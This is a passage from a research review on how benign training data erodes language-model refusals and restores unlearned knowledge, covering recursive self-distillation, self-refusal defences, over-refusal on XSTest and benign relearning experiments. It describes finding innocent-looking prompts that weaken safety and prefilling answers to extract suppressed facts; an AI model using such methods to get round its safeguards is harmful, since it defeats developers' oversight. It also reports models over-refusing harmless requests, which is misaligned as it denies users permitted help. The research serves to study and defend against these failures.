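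After off-policy training, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. After on-policy training, it rose to 53% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. StrongREJECT scores were much lower, reaching 24% for Qwen3 and 21% for Phi-4 after off-policy training. After on-policy training, only Phi-4's rise, from 4% to 18%, was statistically significant. The two benchmarks use different questions and judges, but the gap suggests that many of the newly compliant answers contained little seriously harmful content.

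This experiment shows that no stage of the training requires harmful text. It is weak evidence of how often the problem would arise by accident, because the researchers needed a misaligned model and a large search to find the right prompts. Someone who wanted to weaken a model with innocent-looking data could find prompts the same way. A developer could also use the scores to screen data, keeping only the lowest-scoring prompts. After 200 updates on the 20 lowest-scoring prompts, Qwen3's compliance fell from 31% to 28% off-policy and 23% on-policy, but Phi-4's rose from 26% to 55% and 47%. The screen therefore failed on Phi-4. This fits poorly with the finding that random harmless prompts are safe, since prompts chosen to be safer than random ones roughly doubled Phi-4's compliance.

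Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the paper reports a larger increase in compliance with each step up in size. The smallest model became slightly less compliant, while the largest gained 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Part of this trend arises because small models comply more to begin with and have less room to rise. The gains also seem to level off on SORRY-Bench, where the 14-billion-parameter model gained about 66 points in the main experiment. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their context, so the same cue creates a bigger gap between teacher and student.

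### Why a harmless cue could erode refusal

The simplest explanation would be compounding. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and a cue in its context raises this to 10%. The odds of compliance go from 1 in 19 to 1 in 9, a factor of about 2.1, which is a shift of about 0.75 in log-odds. Self-distillation makes the shift permanent. If the cue then has the same effect on the updated model, the next round multiplies the odds by 2.1 again:

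| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 5% | 10% | 19% | 33% | 51% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the cues on the original models and found that they lowered compliance or left it unchanged. Four small shifts therefore can't explain how the model went from rarely complying to complying about half the time, because multiplying the odds by factors of one or less never raises them.

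The researchers hypothesize a subtler form of compounding, in which the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens and the recursion amplifies this change. They found that the KL divergence between the original and the updated model grew with each pass through the data and was concentrated at the start of the response, where safety training has most of its effect. The control cue also fits this explanation. It makes refusing openings that were already likely even more likely, so repetition only reinforces them.

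The invented table of openings shows how a cue could do this without raising compliance at first. In that table, the cue made "Sure" half as likely, "I'm sorry" slightly less likely, and "Thanks" much more likely. If the same relative changes recur for four rounds, "Thanks" rises from 3% to about 96% of openings, "I'm sorry" falls to about 4%, and "Sure" nearly disappears. The model then rarely opens with the standard refusal, even though no round made an openly compliant opening more likely.

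That explanation is incomplete, because a response can open with thanks and still decline, as the original models' responses presumably did. For compliance to rise, the continuation has to change too. Losing the usual opening might be enough to change it on some requests, since a model's later tokens depend so much on its first few. Alternatively, the cue's effect might change, so that a word that makes the original model more cautious makes a slightly altered model less cautious. Measuring compliance with and without the cue after every pass would distinguish these possibilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call their account an initial one and leave open which properties of a cue matter.

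In one control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each original model in the ordinary way on the 20 safe answers that the teacher had produced at the start, and compliance fell slightly. In a second, they ran the off-policy procedure with "Excellent" but kept the teacher frozen at the original model, and compliance did not rise. So neither the text of the safe answers nor the cue's influence on a frozen teacher is enough to cause the harm, and the teacher has to change along with the student.

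Once the model complies with some of the training prompts, the loop trains it on harmful answers, and this probably becomes the main cause of further compliance. Qi and colleagues needed only six updates on harmful answers to undo most of Llama-2's refusals. This effect would help explain the steep rise in the main experiment, but it cannot explain the runs on selected harmless prompts, in which the model never trained on an answer to a harmful request.

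### Compliance without new facts

The loop uses only the prompts, the cue and the model's own output, plus a sentence or two of general comment from another model in the simulated-user runs. None of this text contains the hazardous information requested in SORRY-Bench, so if the altered models gave any accurate dangerous detail, it was already in their weights. New knowledge is therefore not a plausible explanation for the higher scores.

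The scores show that the models became more willing to answer, not that suppressed knowledge became usable again. Qwen3 and Phi-4 had gone through refusal training, not unlearning, and SORRY-Bench does not measure whether answers are correct. One sample answer from the altered Qwen3 model, a guide to killing a polar bear, reads like fantasy fiction and equips the hunter with medieval weapons. The answer is compliant but provides little evidence of hidden expertise. To test whether the model's knowledge changed, researchers would have to compare its scores before and after the loop on a test with an answer key, such as WMDP. The comparison would be more informative if it included a model trained on its own outputs without any cue, a baseline that experiments in chemistry have used.

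### Self-generated refusals that make models safer

Several other groups have trained models, some from the same Qwen3 family, on self-generated refusals and reported large gains in safety. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) wanted to restore refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer and often become less safe as they get better at reasoning. Their method, ThinkSafe, uses a frozen copy of the model to generate responses. Before each harmful prompt, they add an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. They add nothing to harmless prompts. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, discards any unsafe responses, and the model then trains on the rest without seeing the instruction. They generate the dataset only once.

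ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's share of harmful responses from 35.1% to 9.1% on HarmBench and from 38.4% to 7.4% on WildJailbreak, two collections of harmful requests. Over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, rose only from 0.4% to 1.2% on XSTest, the usual test for it. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 76.1% to 78.4%.

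For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained the same model on SafeChain, a dataset of safe responses and reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The share of harmful responses to StrongREJECT prompts rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. Evidently, safe text can weaken refusal even when it comes from another model, much as ordinary instruction data did in earlier fine-tuning experiments.

Training a model on its own refusals can also make it refuse more than intended. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) adapted ThinkSafe's recipe to the narrower goal of making Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They first tried each prompt once with an instruction to refuse, but nearly 20% of the prompts produced no usable refusal. Retrying those prompts with progressively stronger instructions reduced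 that share to 0.2%. They then trained the model on the refusals alone.

Refusal of manipulative political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. Average harmful output across three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, even though every training prompt was political. But refusals on XSTest also rose, from 2% to 74%. The model had learned to refuse broadly, much as the models in the recursive loop learned to comply broadly from 20 prompts.

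Mixing harmless examples into the training data reversed much of the over-refusal. The over-refusal rate was 15.2% when another model had written the answers, but 5.2% when the researchers used the model's own verified answers to nearly the same prompts. The most targeted remedy was to add harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. On unseen pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts, wrongful refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

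*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) makes the teacher refuse without instructing it to. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a refusal direction, of the kind Arditi and colleagues found, added at every token, so it refuses harmful and harmless requests alike. The student writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful prompts and trains with the on-policy loss. The loss covers only 50 tokens typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" or "illegal", a restriction meant to protect the model's other abilities.

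Across seven safety benchmarks, SafeSteer lowered the average rate of harmful responses from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% on Llama-3-8B. Average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following changed by less than one point on all four models in the study. None of these five benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could miss the unnecessary refusals that López-Ávila and colleagues found.

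One failed variant of SafeSteer shows that a student can still give harmful responses when its teacher refuses everything. SafeSteer normally chooses the 50 tokens by comparing the two models' probabilities along responses written by the refusing teacher. When the researchers used responses from the unmodified Llama-3-8B instead, the list consisted largely of paragraph breaks and other formatting. Training then taught the student to insert empty lines, and its rate of harmful responses on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, rose from 1% to 75%. The teacher still refused everything, but what the student learned depended on which part of the teacher's behaviour the loss targeted.

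The closest method to the recursive loop is in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026), which uses the on-policy loss to defend models against jailbreaks, prompts rewritten to get past refusal. The student sees the rewritten prompt, while the teacher sees the original request, which it normally refuses. If the student starts to give a harmful answer, the teacher's probabilities at each token train it to turn back towards a refusal. A judge model selects only harmful responses for this correction. The teacher stays frozen during each round. The researchers then generate new attacks against the trained student, which becomes the teacher for the next round.

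The share of 100 harmful behaviours for which at least one attack succeeded fell from 100% to 14% on Qwen2.5-14B after five rounds, and from 100% to 8% on Llama-3-8B after seven. The models also became much less useful. The share of XSTest prompts they answered dropped from 84% to 31% for Qwen and from 80% to 44% for Llama. One Qwen refusal described terminating a Python process as inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing so.

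It is hard to rank these methods by how much they increase refusals, because the researchers used different models, judges and training prompts. But the increases vary enough to matter, from less than one percentage point with ThinkSafe on Qwen3-8B to 72 points when López-Ávila and colleagues trained the same model on refusals alone.

### Which differences have been tested

| Method | Text or change that makes the teacher refuse | Teacher during training | Safeguard for harmless answers |
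|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-distillation | None, except with the control cue | Changes after every update | None |
| ThinkSafe | Instruction to refuse | Frozen; generates the data once | The model's own answers to harmless prompts |
| Boundary-aware self-distillation | Instruction to refuse, strengthened if needed | Frozen; generates the data once | Harmless prompts tied to the original model, in some runs |
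| SafeSteer | Added refusal direction | Frozen | Loss on 50 tokens only |
| Adversarial self-distillation | Original request in place of the jailbreak | Changes between rounds | Harmless prompts tied to the model from the start of the round |

The evidence is most direct for the frozen teacher. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed only that feature in the off-policy loop, compliance no longer rose. A baseline tested by Lee and colleagues shows that the on-policy loss is not dangerous in itself. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with that loss, a frozen teacher and an instruction to refuse harmful prompts, and the average of the model's three harmful-response rates and its over-refusal rate fell from 48.2% to 28.9%.

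A changing teacher is not always dangerous either. In adversarial self-distillation on Qwen2.5-14B, the teacher changed four times, with no instruction to refuse, and the model became steadily harder to attack. But the teacher changed 80 or more times in the recursive loop. The researchers also left out requests that the teacher complied with, and the teacher's context always made refusal more likely than the student's did. This last difference may matter most, because the control cue in the recursive loop also made refusal more likely, and compliance did not rise even though the teacher changed after every update.

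When Lee and colleagues left out the instruction to refuse, they sampled five responses per prompt and kept a prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B then averaged 21.3% on the same combined measure, slightly worse than the untrained model's 19.6% and much worse than ThinkSafe's 4.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the stricter filter also changes which prompts are kept. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has about a 3% chance of passing, while one that it answers safely 95% of the time has about a 77% chance. The model therefore trained mostly on requests it already refused. Even so, the result agrees with the control in which ordinary fine-tuning on 20 safe answers barely changed compliance. Training a model once on its own unprompted refusals seems to have almost no effect.

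A single round of training on safe but more forthcoming answers also appears to leave most models' safety intact. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had models rewrite their responses to sensitive prompts to meet any legitimate need behind the request, and kept only the rewrites that a judge found more helpful. After fine-tuning on these, Llama-3.1-8B gave the more helpful response in 89.7% of comparisons with the original model and the less helpful one in 9.1%. For nearly all of the seven models, the judge rated the new responses as safe as the old ones, though Mistral's models did not clearly become more helpful. The models were not instructed to refuse, but they were trained for only one round, so a small shift could not grow over repeated rounds.

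The evidence on harmless data is more about over-refusal than lost refusals. Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed the term that ties the student's answers on harmless prompts to the teacher's, and after one round Llama-3-8B answered none of the XSTest prompts, compared with 75.6% when they kept the term. This is strong evidence that the term prevents a model from refusing everything, but it doesn't show whether the term would also prevent a model from complying with everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed random harmless prompts into their loop, and these usually didn't prevent the model from complying with everything. However, the same changing teacher answered those prompts, with the same cue, so they didn't tie the model to its original behaviour.

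No comparable experiment has tested filtering in the recursive loop. A classifier that removed unsafe responses before each update would stop the model from training on its own harmful answers. It would not help in the runs on harmless prompts, where there were no harmful answers to remove, and it might let through early responses that still decline but open slightly differently. This matters for ThinkSafe because Lee and colleagues suggest extending it to iterative self-training. If each new model generated the data for the next, there would be no frozen teacher, and only the instruction to refuse and the filter would be left to prevent the drift.

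## How harmless data restores unlearned knowledge

The models in the recursive loop had only had refusal training, so a change in willingness was enough to explain why they began to comply. Such a change is unlikely to fully explain benign relearning, in which an unlearned model starts correctly answering questions about the forget set that it had been getting wrong before harmless training.

### How the experiments work

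A benign relearning experiment has four stages:

1. A base model has learned some material, in pretraining or through later fine-tuning.
2. An unlearning method changes the base model to remove the forget set, which produces the unlearned model.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, called the relearn set, produces the relearned model.
4. Researchers question the relearned model about a target set, which is all or part of the forget set and does not overlap with the relearn set.

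If the second stage had really removed the material, the third would bring nothing back.

Researchers already knew that a little further training on the forget set quickly restores an unlearned model's knowledge, which is not very surprising because the training exposes the model to the answers again. Shengyuan Hu, Yiwei Fu and colleagues tried harmless text instead, in work presented at a 2024 workshop and published in 2025 as *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. According to Yoon and colleagues, Hu's group made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on character descriptions written by a GPT model. The descriptions contained general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, but the model then reproduced the unlearned passage. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that fine-tuning on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning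 of business questions.

### The case for subject matter

An obvious explanation for the Harry Potter result is that training on text about a subject restores the model's other knowledge of that subject. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, tested this with BLUR, a benchmark for unlearning. For each of three tasks, they prepared relearn sets with three degrees of similarity to the forgotten material.

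| Task | Forgotten material | Close set | Middle set | Distant set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Harry Potter trivia | Text about Harry Potter himself | Wizards and magic in general | Lorem Ipsum filler |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology and computer security | Loosely related passages based on public articles | College biology | Lorem Ipsum filler |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people | Films and celebrities | Popular car brands | Lorem Ipsum filler |

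They measured recovery with ROUGE-L recall, which compares the new answer with the one the base model gave before unlearning:

R = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the base model's answer

The common subsequence consists of words that appear in both answers in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the base model answered "Harry sees his parents" and the relearned model answers "Harry sees an owl", R is 2/4, or 0.5, even though the second answer is wrong. The score is therefore only a rough measure of recovered knowledge.

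Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between training the model to diverge from its original predictions on the forget set and training it to stay close to them on the retain set.

| Task | Method | Unlearned | Close set | Middle set | Distant set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WHP | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
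| WHP | SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RWKU | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU | SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

In eight of the nine rows, the score rises as the relearn set gets closer. Hu and colleagues conclude that recovery tends to increase with the relevance of the relearning text.

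The RWKU rows fit this conclusion least well. Text about car brands has no obvious connection to the lives of famous people, yet it restored almost as much knowledge as text about films and celebrities, and slightly more after unlearning with NPO. Lorem Ipsum lowered the score in all three RWKU rows, although the paper states that relearning raised it for every dataset and method.

Some of the rise in WMDP scores may also reflect more fluent writing rather than recovered knowledge. Hu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 1 for text the base model predicts perfectly and higher for less predictable text. The base model's answers to the forget questions scored 1.5, but answers after gradient ascent scored 229, so many were probably close to gibberish. Fine-tuning on fluent English could make the model's sentences normal again, and normal sentences share more words with the original answers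 whether or not the facts are right.

### Equal training and the best step

Yoon and colleagues suspected that BLUR's ordering came partly from how BLUR measures recovery. The relearn sets differ in size, and BLUR trains on each for a fixed number of passes, so a larger set gives the model more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak.

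They repeated the experiments with gradient ascent and NPO, giving every relearn set within a task the same number of steps: 30 for WHP, 9 for WMDP and 4 for RWKU. They scored the model after each step and kept its best result. The close sets lost most of their advantage. The middle sets often did nearly as well, and on WHP even Lorem Ipsum restored about as much as the other two.

Equal training is clearly the fairer comparison. Keeping the best step is more debatable, because it treats a relearn set that causes a brief spike the same as one whose effect lasts. Unequal training also can't explain every gap in BLUR. On WMDP, the close and middle sets already had the same number of steps in BLUR's one-pass evaluation, and the close set still finished well ahead after NPO. Yoon and colleagues found that the middle set led after two steps, so the ranking there depends on the number of training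 steps.

### Subject matter against sentence form

Yoon and colleagues tested their explanation on TOFU, the dataset of fictitious authors. Hu and colleagues had left it out of their relearning tests because invented facts made it hard to define levels of relevance. Yoon's group took a Llama-2-7B chat model trained on all 200 authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The target questions ask for an author's full name, given details such as a date and place of birth. For example, one asks for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain day in 1956, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

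They then built two relearn sets. The topical set contains all the other questions about the ten forgotten authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The similar-form set contains questions that ask for full names, as the target questions do, but about authors the model was supposed to remember.

Their measure of form is based on the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another:

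Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here |s| is the length of a string in characters. Changing "Who wrote Emma?", which has 15 characters, to "Who wrote Dune?" takes four substitutions, so the similarity is 1 − 4/15, or about 0.73. Changing "Who wrote Emma?" to "Is Emma long?" takes 12 edits, so the similarity is only 0.20 even though both questions are about the same book, because the measure compares characters and doesn't account for meaning or grammar.

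Averaged over all pairs of sentences, the set with similar form scored 0.4513 against the target set, and the topical set scored 0.2349. The topical set's score is not far above that of unrelated text, since Lorem Ipsum scored about 0.18 against BLUR's targets. Two measures that do account for grammar, one based on parts of speech and one on parse trees, also placed the set with similar form closer to the target set.

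An answer counted as a recovery only if it contained the author's exact full name. The table shows one set of results and a control, in which Yoon and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had never been trained on information about the ten authors.

| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned model, topical set | Unlearned model, similar form | Control model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
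| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The control model, which did not have the ten authors in its weights, could not produce their names after either kind of training. The relearn sets therefore did not teach the names, so the unlearned model must have kept them. Researchers can use held-out-fact tests to apply the same reasoning to models for which no such control exists.

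The topical set failed even though its questions and answers are full of the missing names. After training on many sentences about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the model still could not give his name when asked who was born in Kuwait City. A likely reason is that the topical set trains the model to recall facts when given a name, while the test requires it to recall a name when given facts.

The pattern held for all three unlearning methods and for a smaller model, Phi-1.5B. SCRUB suppressed the names fastest, but training on questions of similar form restored them completely. Recovery was also faster when Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, than when they updated the whole model.

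The sample is small, however. The reported rates come in steps of ten percentage points, which fits one question for each of ten authors, so the difference between 70% and 80% is probably a single name. The two research groups also define "topic" differently. Yoon and colleagues treat a question about another invented author as off topic, but by BLUR's standards it would probably belong in the middle set, as general text about wizards does for Harry Potter. The experiment shows that training data can restore forgotten material if it shares the same type of question, but that sharing a person is not enough. It does not rule out a role for the broader subject.

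Two further experiments used subjects other than invented authors. In the first, Yoon and colleagues made Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter by gradient ascent and tested it on ten trivia questions. Training on text about the series then had little effect, even though the text fully or partly answered five of the ten questions. Training on questions in the same form about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and other characters had a strong effect, sometimes raising scores above those of the original model. Recovered knowledge alone can't explain scores that high. This version of Llama had no chat training, and the judge rated how well each response answered its question, so the model may have learned from the examples how to answer questions.

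The second experiment addresses that objection. Yoon and colleagues had a model unlearn WMDP's biology papers and asked it five questions about one of them, a review of two enzymes. One relearn set imitated the test questions but had nonsensical content. The other imitated the review's sentences but replaced the key terms, so enzymes became caravans and a "HEXXH motif" became a "basilican motif". The second set restored far more knowledge, so practice in the test's format was evidently not the main cause of the recovery. After about 24 training steps on this set, the model scored close to its original level.

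This relearn set, however, kept the enzyme's abbreviation, ACE, and phrases about catalysis and cells. The nonsense-text experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of form from that of some topical vocabulary, and the TOFU experiment remains the clearer comparison.

### Why shared form helps

To see how training on one text can restore another, consider a single small update. Let g_R be the gradient of the loss on the relearn set, let g_T be the gradient of the loss on the target set, and let η be the size of the step. The step changes the loss on the target set by approximately:

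ΔL_T ≈ −η · (g_T · g_R) = −η · |g_T| · |g_R| · cos φ

Here φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in nearly the same direction, cos φ is close to 1, and training on the relearn set also makes the target answers more likely. If they are at right angles, this training has almost no effect on the target answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to find harmless prompts that weaken refusal.

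Yoon and colleagues measured cos φ in the unlearned model and found it much higher for the set with similar form than for the topical set. Activations at the last token showed the same pattern. This agrees with the recovery rates but doesn't fully explain them. Most tokens in a TOFU answer are stock phrasing, so any two sets that share that phrasing will have similar average gradients, whatever happens to the names.

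They therefore split each answer into a template, the wording that recurs from one answer to the next, and keywords, the specific information to forget. They compared the average loss on each:

Loss ratio = L_template / L_keyword

A ratio near 1 means that unlearning has suppressed both equally. A high ratio means that it has mostly suppressed the template.

The made-up example of the clockmaker's tortoise shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model answers "The tortoise's name is Marzipan", which has five template tokens and one keyword token. The probabilities below are also made up.

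| Stage | Probability of each template token | Probability of "Marzipan" after the template | Loss ratio | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 74% |
| After unlearning | 0.01 | 0.50 | 6.6 | 5 in 100 billion |
| After training on other people's pets | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 39% |

After unlearning, the model almost never gives the right answer, so someone testing it would conclude that it has forgotten the name. But once the sentence has begun, the model is still quite likely to continue with the name. Training on other people's pets makes the model likely to begin the sentence again, so it answers "Marzipan" even though that name isn't in the new training data.

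In the TOFU experiments, the loss ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to repetition in both the questions and the answers. Each set follows one form, so every update pushes against the same few phrases, while each name gets much less pressure.

They also tested this without fine-tuning, by giving the unlearned model a question and the beginning of the answer, up to where the name should come. The model supplied the correct name about 90% of the time, even though unlearning had strongly suppressed its ability to produce that beginning by itself. Qi and colleagues had similarly got harmful answers from safety-trained models by writing the first few tokens for them. In both cases, training had mostly kept the model from starting an answer that it could still finish.

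### Varying the questions before unlearning

If repetition is the problem, varying the forget set should help. In a method called syntactic diversification, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each target question before unlearning. For example, a direct request for an author's full name might become a casual remark about a writer born in Karachi, followed by a question asking if the reader knows the name. They discarded rewordings that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. The average similarity between the relearning questions and the forget questions fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

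After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded set, the model recovered no forgotten names during relearning. The loss ratio settled near 1. When the researchers again supplied the start of each answer, the model gave 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none after that. Rewordings from Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

The models also reached the point of forgetting in fewer steps, which did less damage to their other knowledge. On a combined measure of answer quality from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.16 to 0.31 for the authors the model was supposed to retain and from 0.40 to 0.49 for real authors. The score for general world facts hardly changed.

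The original unlearning was also crude, since a model that scores 0.16 on the authors it should have kept has lost much more than ten names. When Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on the names of retained authors, they were partly repairing its ability to answer questions about any author, and the forgotten names may have come back as part of that repair.

The remedy also hasn't been tested against relearning with varied questions, which might recover more of the knowledge. The relearning questions kept their original form, which no longer resembled the forget set. Methods meant to survive deliberate retraining face a harder test than this one.

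### When "I don't know" stands in for unlearning

Developers sometimes use safety training as an easy form of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues compared it with gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU. They used either ordinary fine-tuning or DPO to teach some models to reply "I don't know" about the forgotten authors. They then fine-tuned all the models on name questions about other authors.

The models with safety training stopped giving the names sooner, but they also relearned them more readily, recovering almost completely within a few steps. The models that unlearned the names through gradient ascent and NPO relearned them too, but their recovery rates stayed consistently lower. A developer who judged the methods only by how quickly the names disappeared would have chosen the ones whose unlearning was easier to reverse.

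This probably happens because safety training teaches the model to answer questions of a certain form with "I don't know", and the relearn set pairs questions of the same form with real answers. A few examples are enough to override the learned reply, and the names are still stored in the model. In this case, relearning mostly changes whether the model gives them. Models unlearned with gradient ascent were not trained to reply "I don't know", so their recovery is closer to suppressed knowledge becoming usable again.

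### What sentence form might mean for refusals

None of these experiments used refusals of harmful requests, so the following is inference. Refusals are about as repetitive as training data can be, because they use a few stock openings. If unlearning on repetitive data mostly suppresses a template, refusal training may mostly teach the model to attach a template to certain kinds of question. Training on full answers to harmless questions with similar wording, such as how to kill a computer process, could then weaken refusals. This would help explain why ordinary instruction data can weaken a safeguard.

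The shared-form explanation predicts that training an unlearned model on its own flat refusals would restore very little knowledge, because a refusal shares hardly any wording with a hazardous answer and the dangerous question does not normally count towards the loss. The refusals would add a second barrier in front of whatever knowledge the model still stores.

Safe completions look riskier than flat refusals. The circuit template that GPT-5 gave in place of pyrotechnic specifications resembles the altered enzyme review. That review kept the sentences of the forgotten text but replaced the key terms, and training on it restored almost all the forgotten knowledge. An unlearned model trained on many such answers might regain the structure of the forgotten ones, and the missing details are already in its weights. Full, harmless answers in the style of the forget set, such as ordinary microbiology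 written like a research paper, could have the same effect. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one unlearned model on flat refusals, safe completions and harmless explanations in turn, with the same number of steps for each.

The remedy might also work for safety data, where varied requests and refusals would give the model less of a fixed pattern to rely on. The closely matched harmful and harmless prompts that López-Ávila and colleagues used may have reduced over-refusal because the wording alone no longer determined the reply.

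### Recovery after general instruction training

Sometimes the harmless data share no subject or obvious sentence form with what the model forgot. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, used MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles published after Llama-2's release. The base model is Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on two random groups of these articles, one to forget and one to retain.

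Klochkov's unlearning method lowers the probability of the forgotten articles while keeping the model close to a reference copy of itself. The reference, or mean teacher, is a running average of the model's own past weights:

θ′ ← (1 − ηκ) · θ′ + ηκ · θ

Here θ is the current model, θ′ is the reference, η is the learning rate, and κ controls how quickly the reference follows the model. Each step is small because the reference stays close, but the model can still move far from its starting point because the reference moves with it. For the forget term, Klochkov uses −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct next token. This loss is about 4.6 when p is 0.99 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so it penalises the model most on text it has memorised.

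The method reduced the model's knowledge of the forgotten articles, but it also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The answers suggest broad damage. Asked which three German nuclear plants had gone offline, one unlearned model produced two garbled names, then "Neckarwestheim", which is part of the correct answer, and then a claim that nobody knows how many reactors there are.

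Klochkov fine-tuned the model on Magpie-Pro-300K-Filtered to restore its ability to answer questions. This general instruction dataset is unlikely to overlap with the news articles. The final column of the table gives the scores of a model that was never trained on the forgotten articles.

| Test | Original | Unlearned | After instruction training | Never saw the articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from forgotten articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 | 33.1 |
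| Facts from retained articles | 55.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Exact wording of forgotten articles | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| MMLU | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 | Not reported |

Klochkov concludes that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. But instruction training could simply have made the model better at answering questions, which would raise its score on almost any test, and its MMLU score did recover completely.

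That kind of general repair cannot account for most of the rise. The benchmark divided the articles at random, so if the model had only become better at answering questions, its scores on both groups should have improved by similar amounts. Instead, scores rose by 17.9 points on the forgotten articles and by 2.2 on the retained ones. Scores on the retained articles had less room to recover, because unlearning had lowered them by only 3.6 points. But that small drop also means that damage to general question answering can explain only a small part of the 24-point fall on the forgotten articles. The rest was specific to those articles, and training on data that never mention them reversed about three quarters of the whole fall.

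General repair may still have triggered the recovery. Unlearning could have damaged shared mechanisms that the forgotten facts depended on more than the retained ones did. Repairing those mechanisms would make the stored facts usable again, which is recovery in the full sense, even though the repair did not target them. The exact wording of the articles hardly returned, so the repair did not reverse everything unlearning had done.

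A useful control would give the same instruction training to the model that never saw the articles. Its score might rise a few points from 33.1, and that increase should be subtracted from the estimate of recovery. The paper also attributes these results to a longer unlearning run, but the starting score of 40.2 is closer to the shorter run's average of 40.0 on the forgotten facts than to the longer run's 24.8. If the model came from the shorter run, heavier unlearning might have left less to recover.

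### When unrelated text restores nothing

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide contrary evidence in *Beyond forgetting*, first released in January 2026. They worked with representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU. They replaced RMU's random target with directions in the model's activations that correspond to concepts such as truthfulness or refusal. Some versions pushed the activations on forget-set text along such a direction, and others removed the direction from those activations. The methods lowered scores on WMDP, in the strongest cases to about the level of guessing.

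The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 samples of three kinds of text. A few samples from the forget set restored the knowledge fully, and so did related material, such as general biology papers. Wikipedia articles did not restore it. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask the knowledge. But why did Wikipedia articles fail to restore biology knowledge when Klochkov's general instructions could bring back news stories?

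The choice of retain set is one possible explanation. During unlearning, Dang and colleagues kept the model's activations on Wikipedia articles from Wikitext close to their original values. They later fine-tuned it on different articles from the same collection. The model had never lost its ability to handle such text, so the fine-tuning had little to repair. In the gradient formula, g_R was probably small, or pointed away from anything that unlearning had changed. Klochkov's instruction data, by contrast, required an ability that unlearning had visibly damaged.

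The amount of damage differed too. Klochkov's model fell from 40.0% to 33.2% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, so it lost about 45% of its margin over guessing. The models that Dang and colleagues tested for recovery lost 2% to 27% of theirs. If general repair sometimes brings back forgotten knowledge as a by-product, less damaged models should recover it less often.

The test format might also matter. Models answer WMDP questions by choosing a letter, whereas in the other experiments they had to write their answers out. WMDP therefore has no answer template to suppress or restore, so the mechanism that Yoon and colleagues describe would be hard to detect with it.

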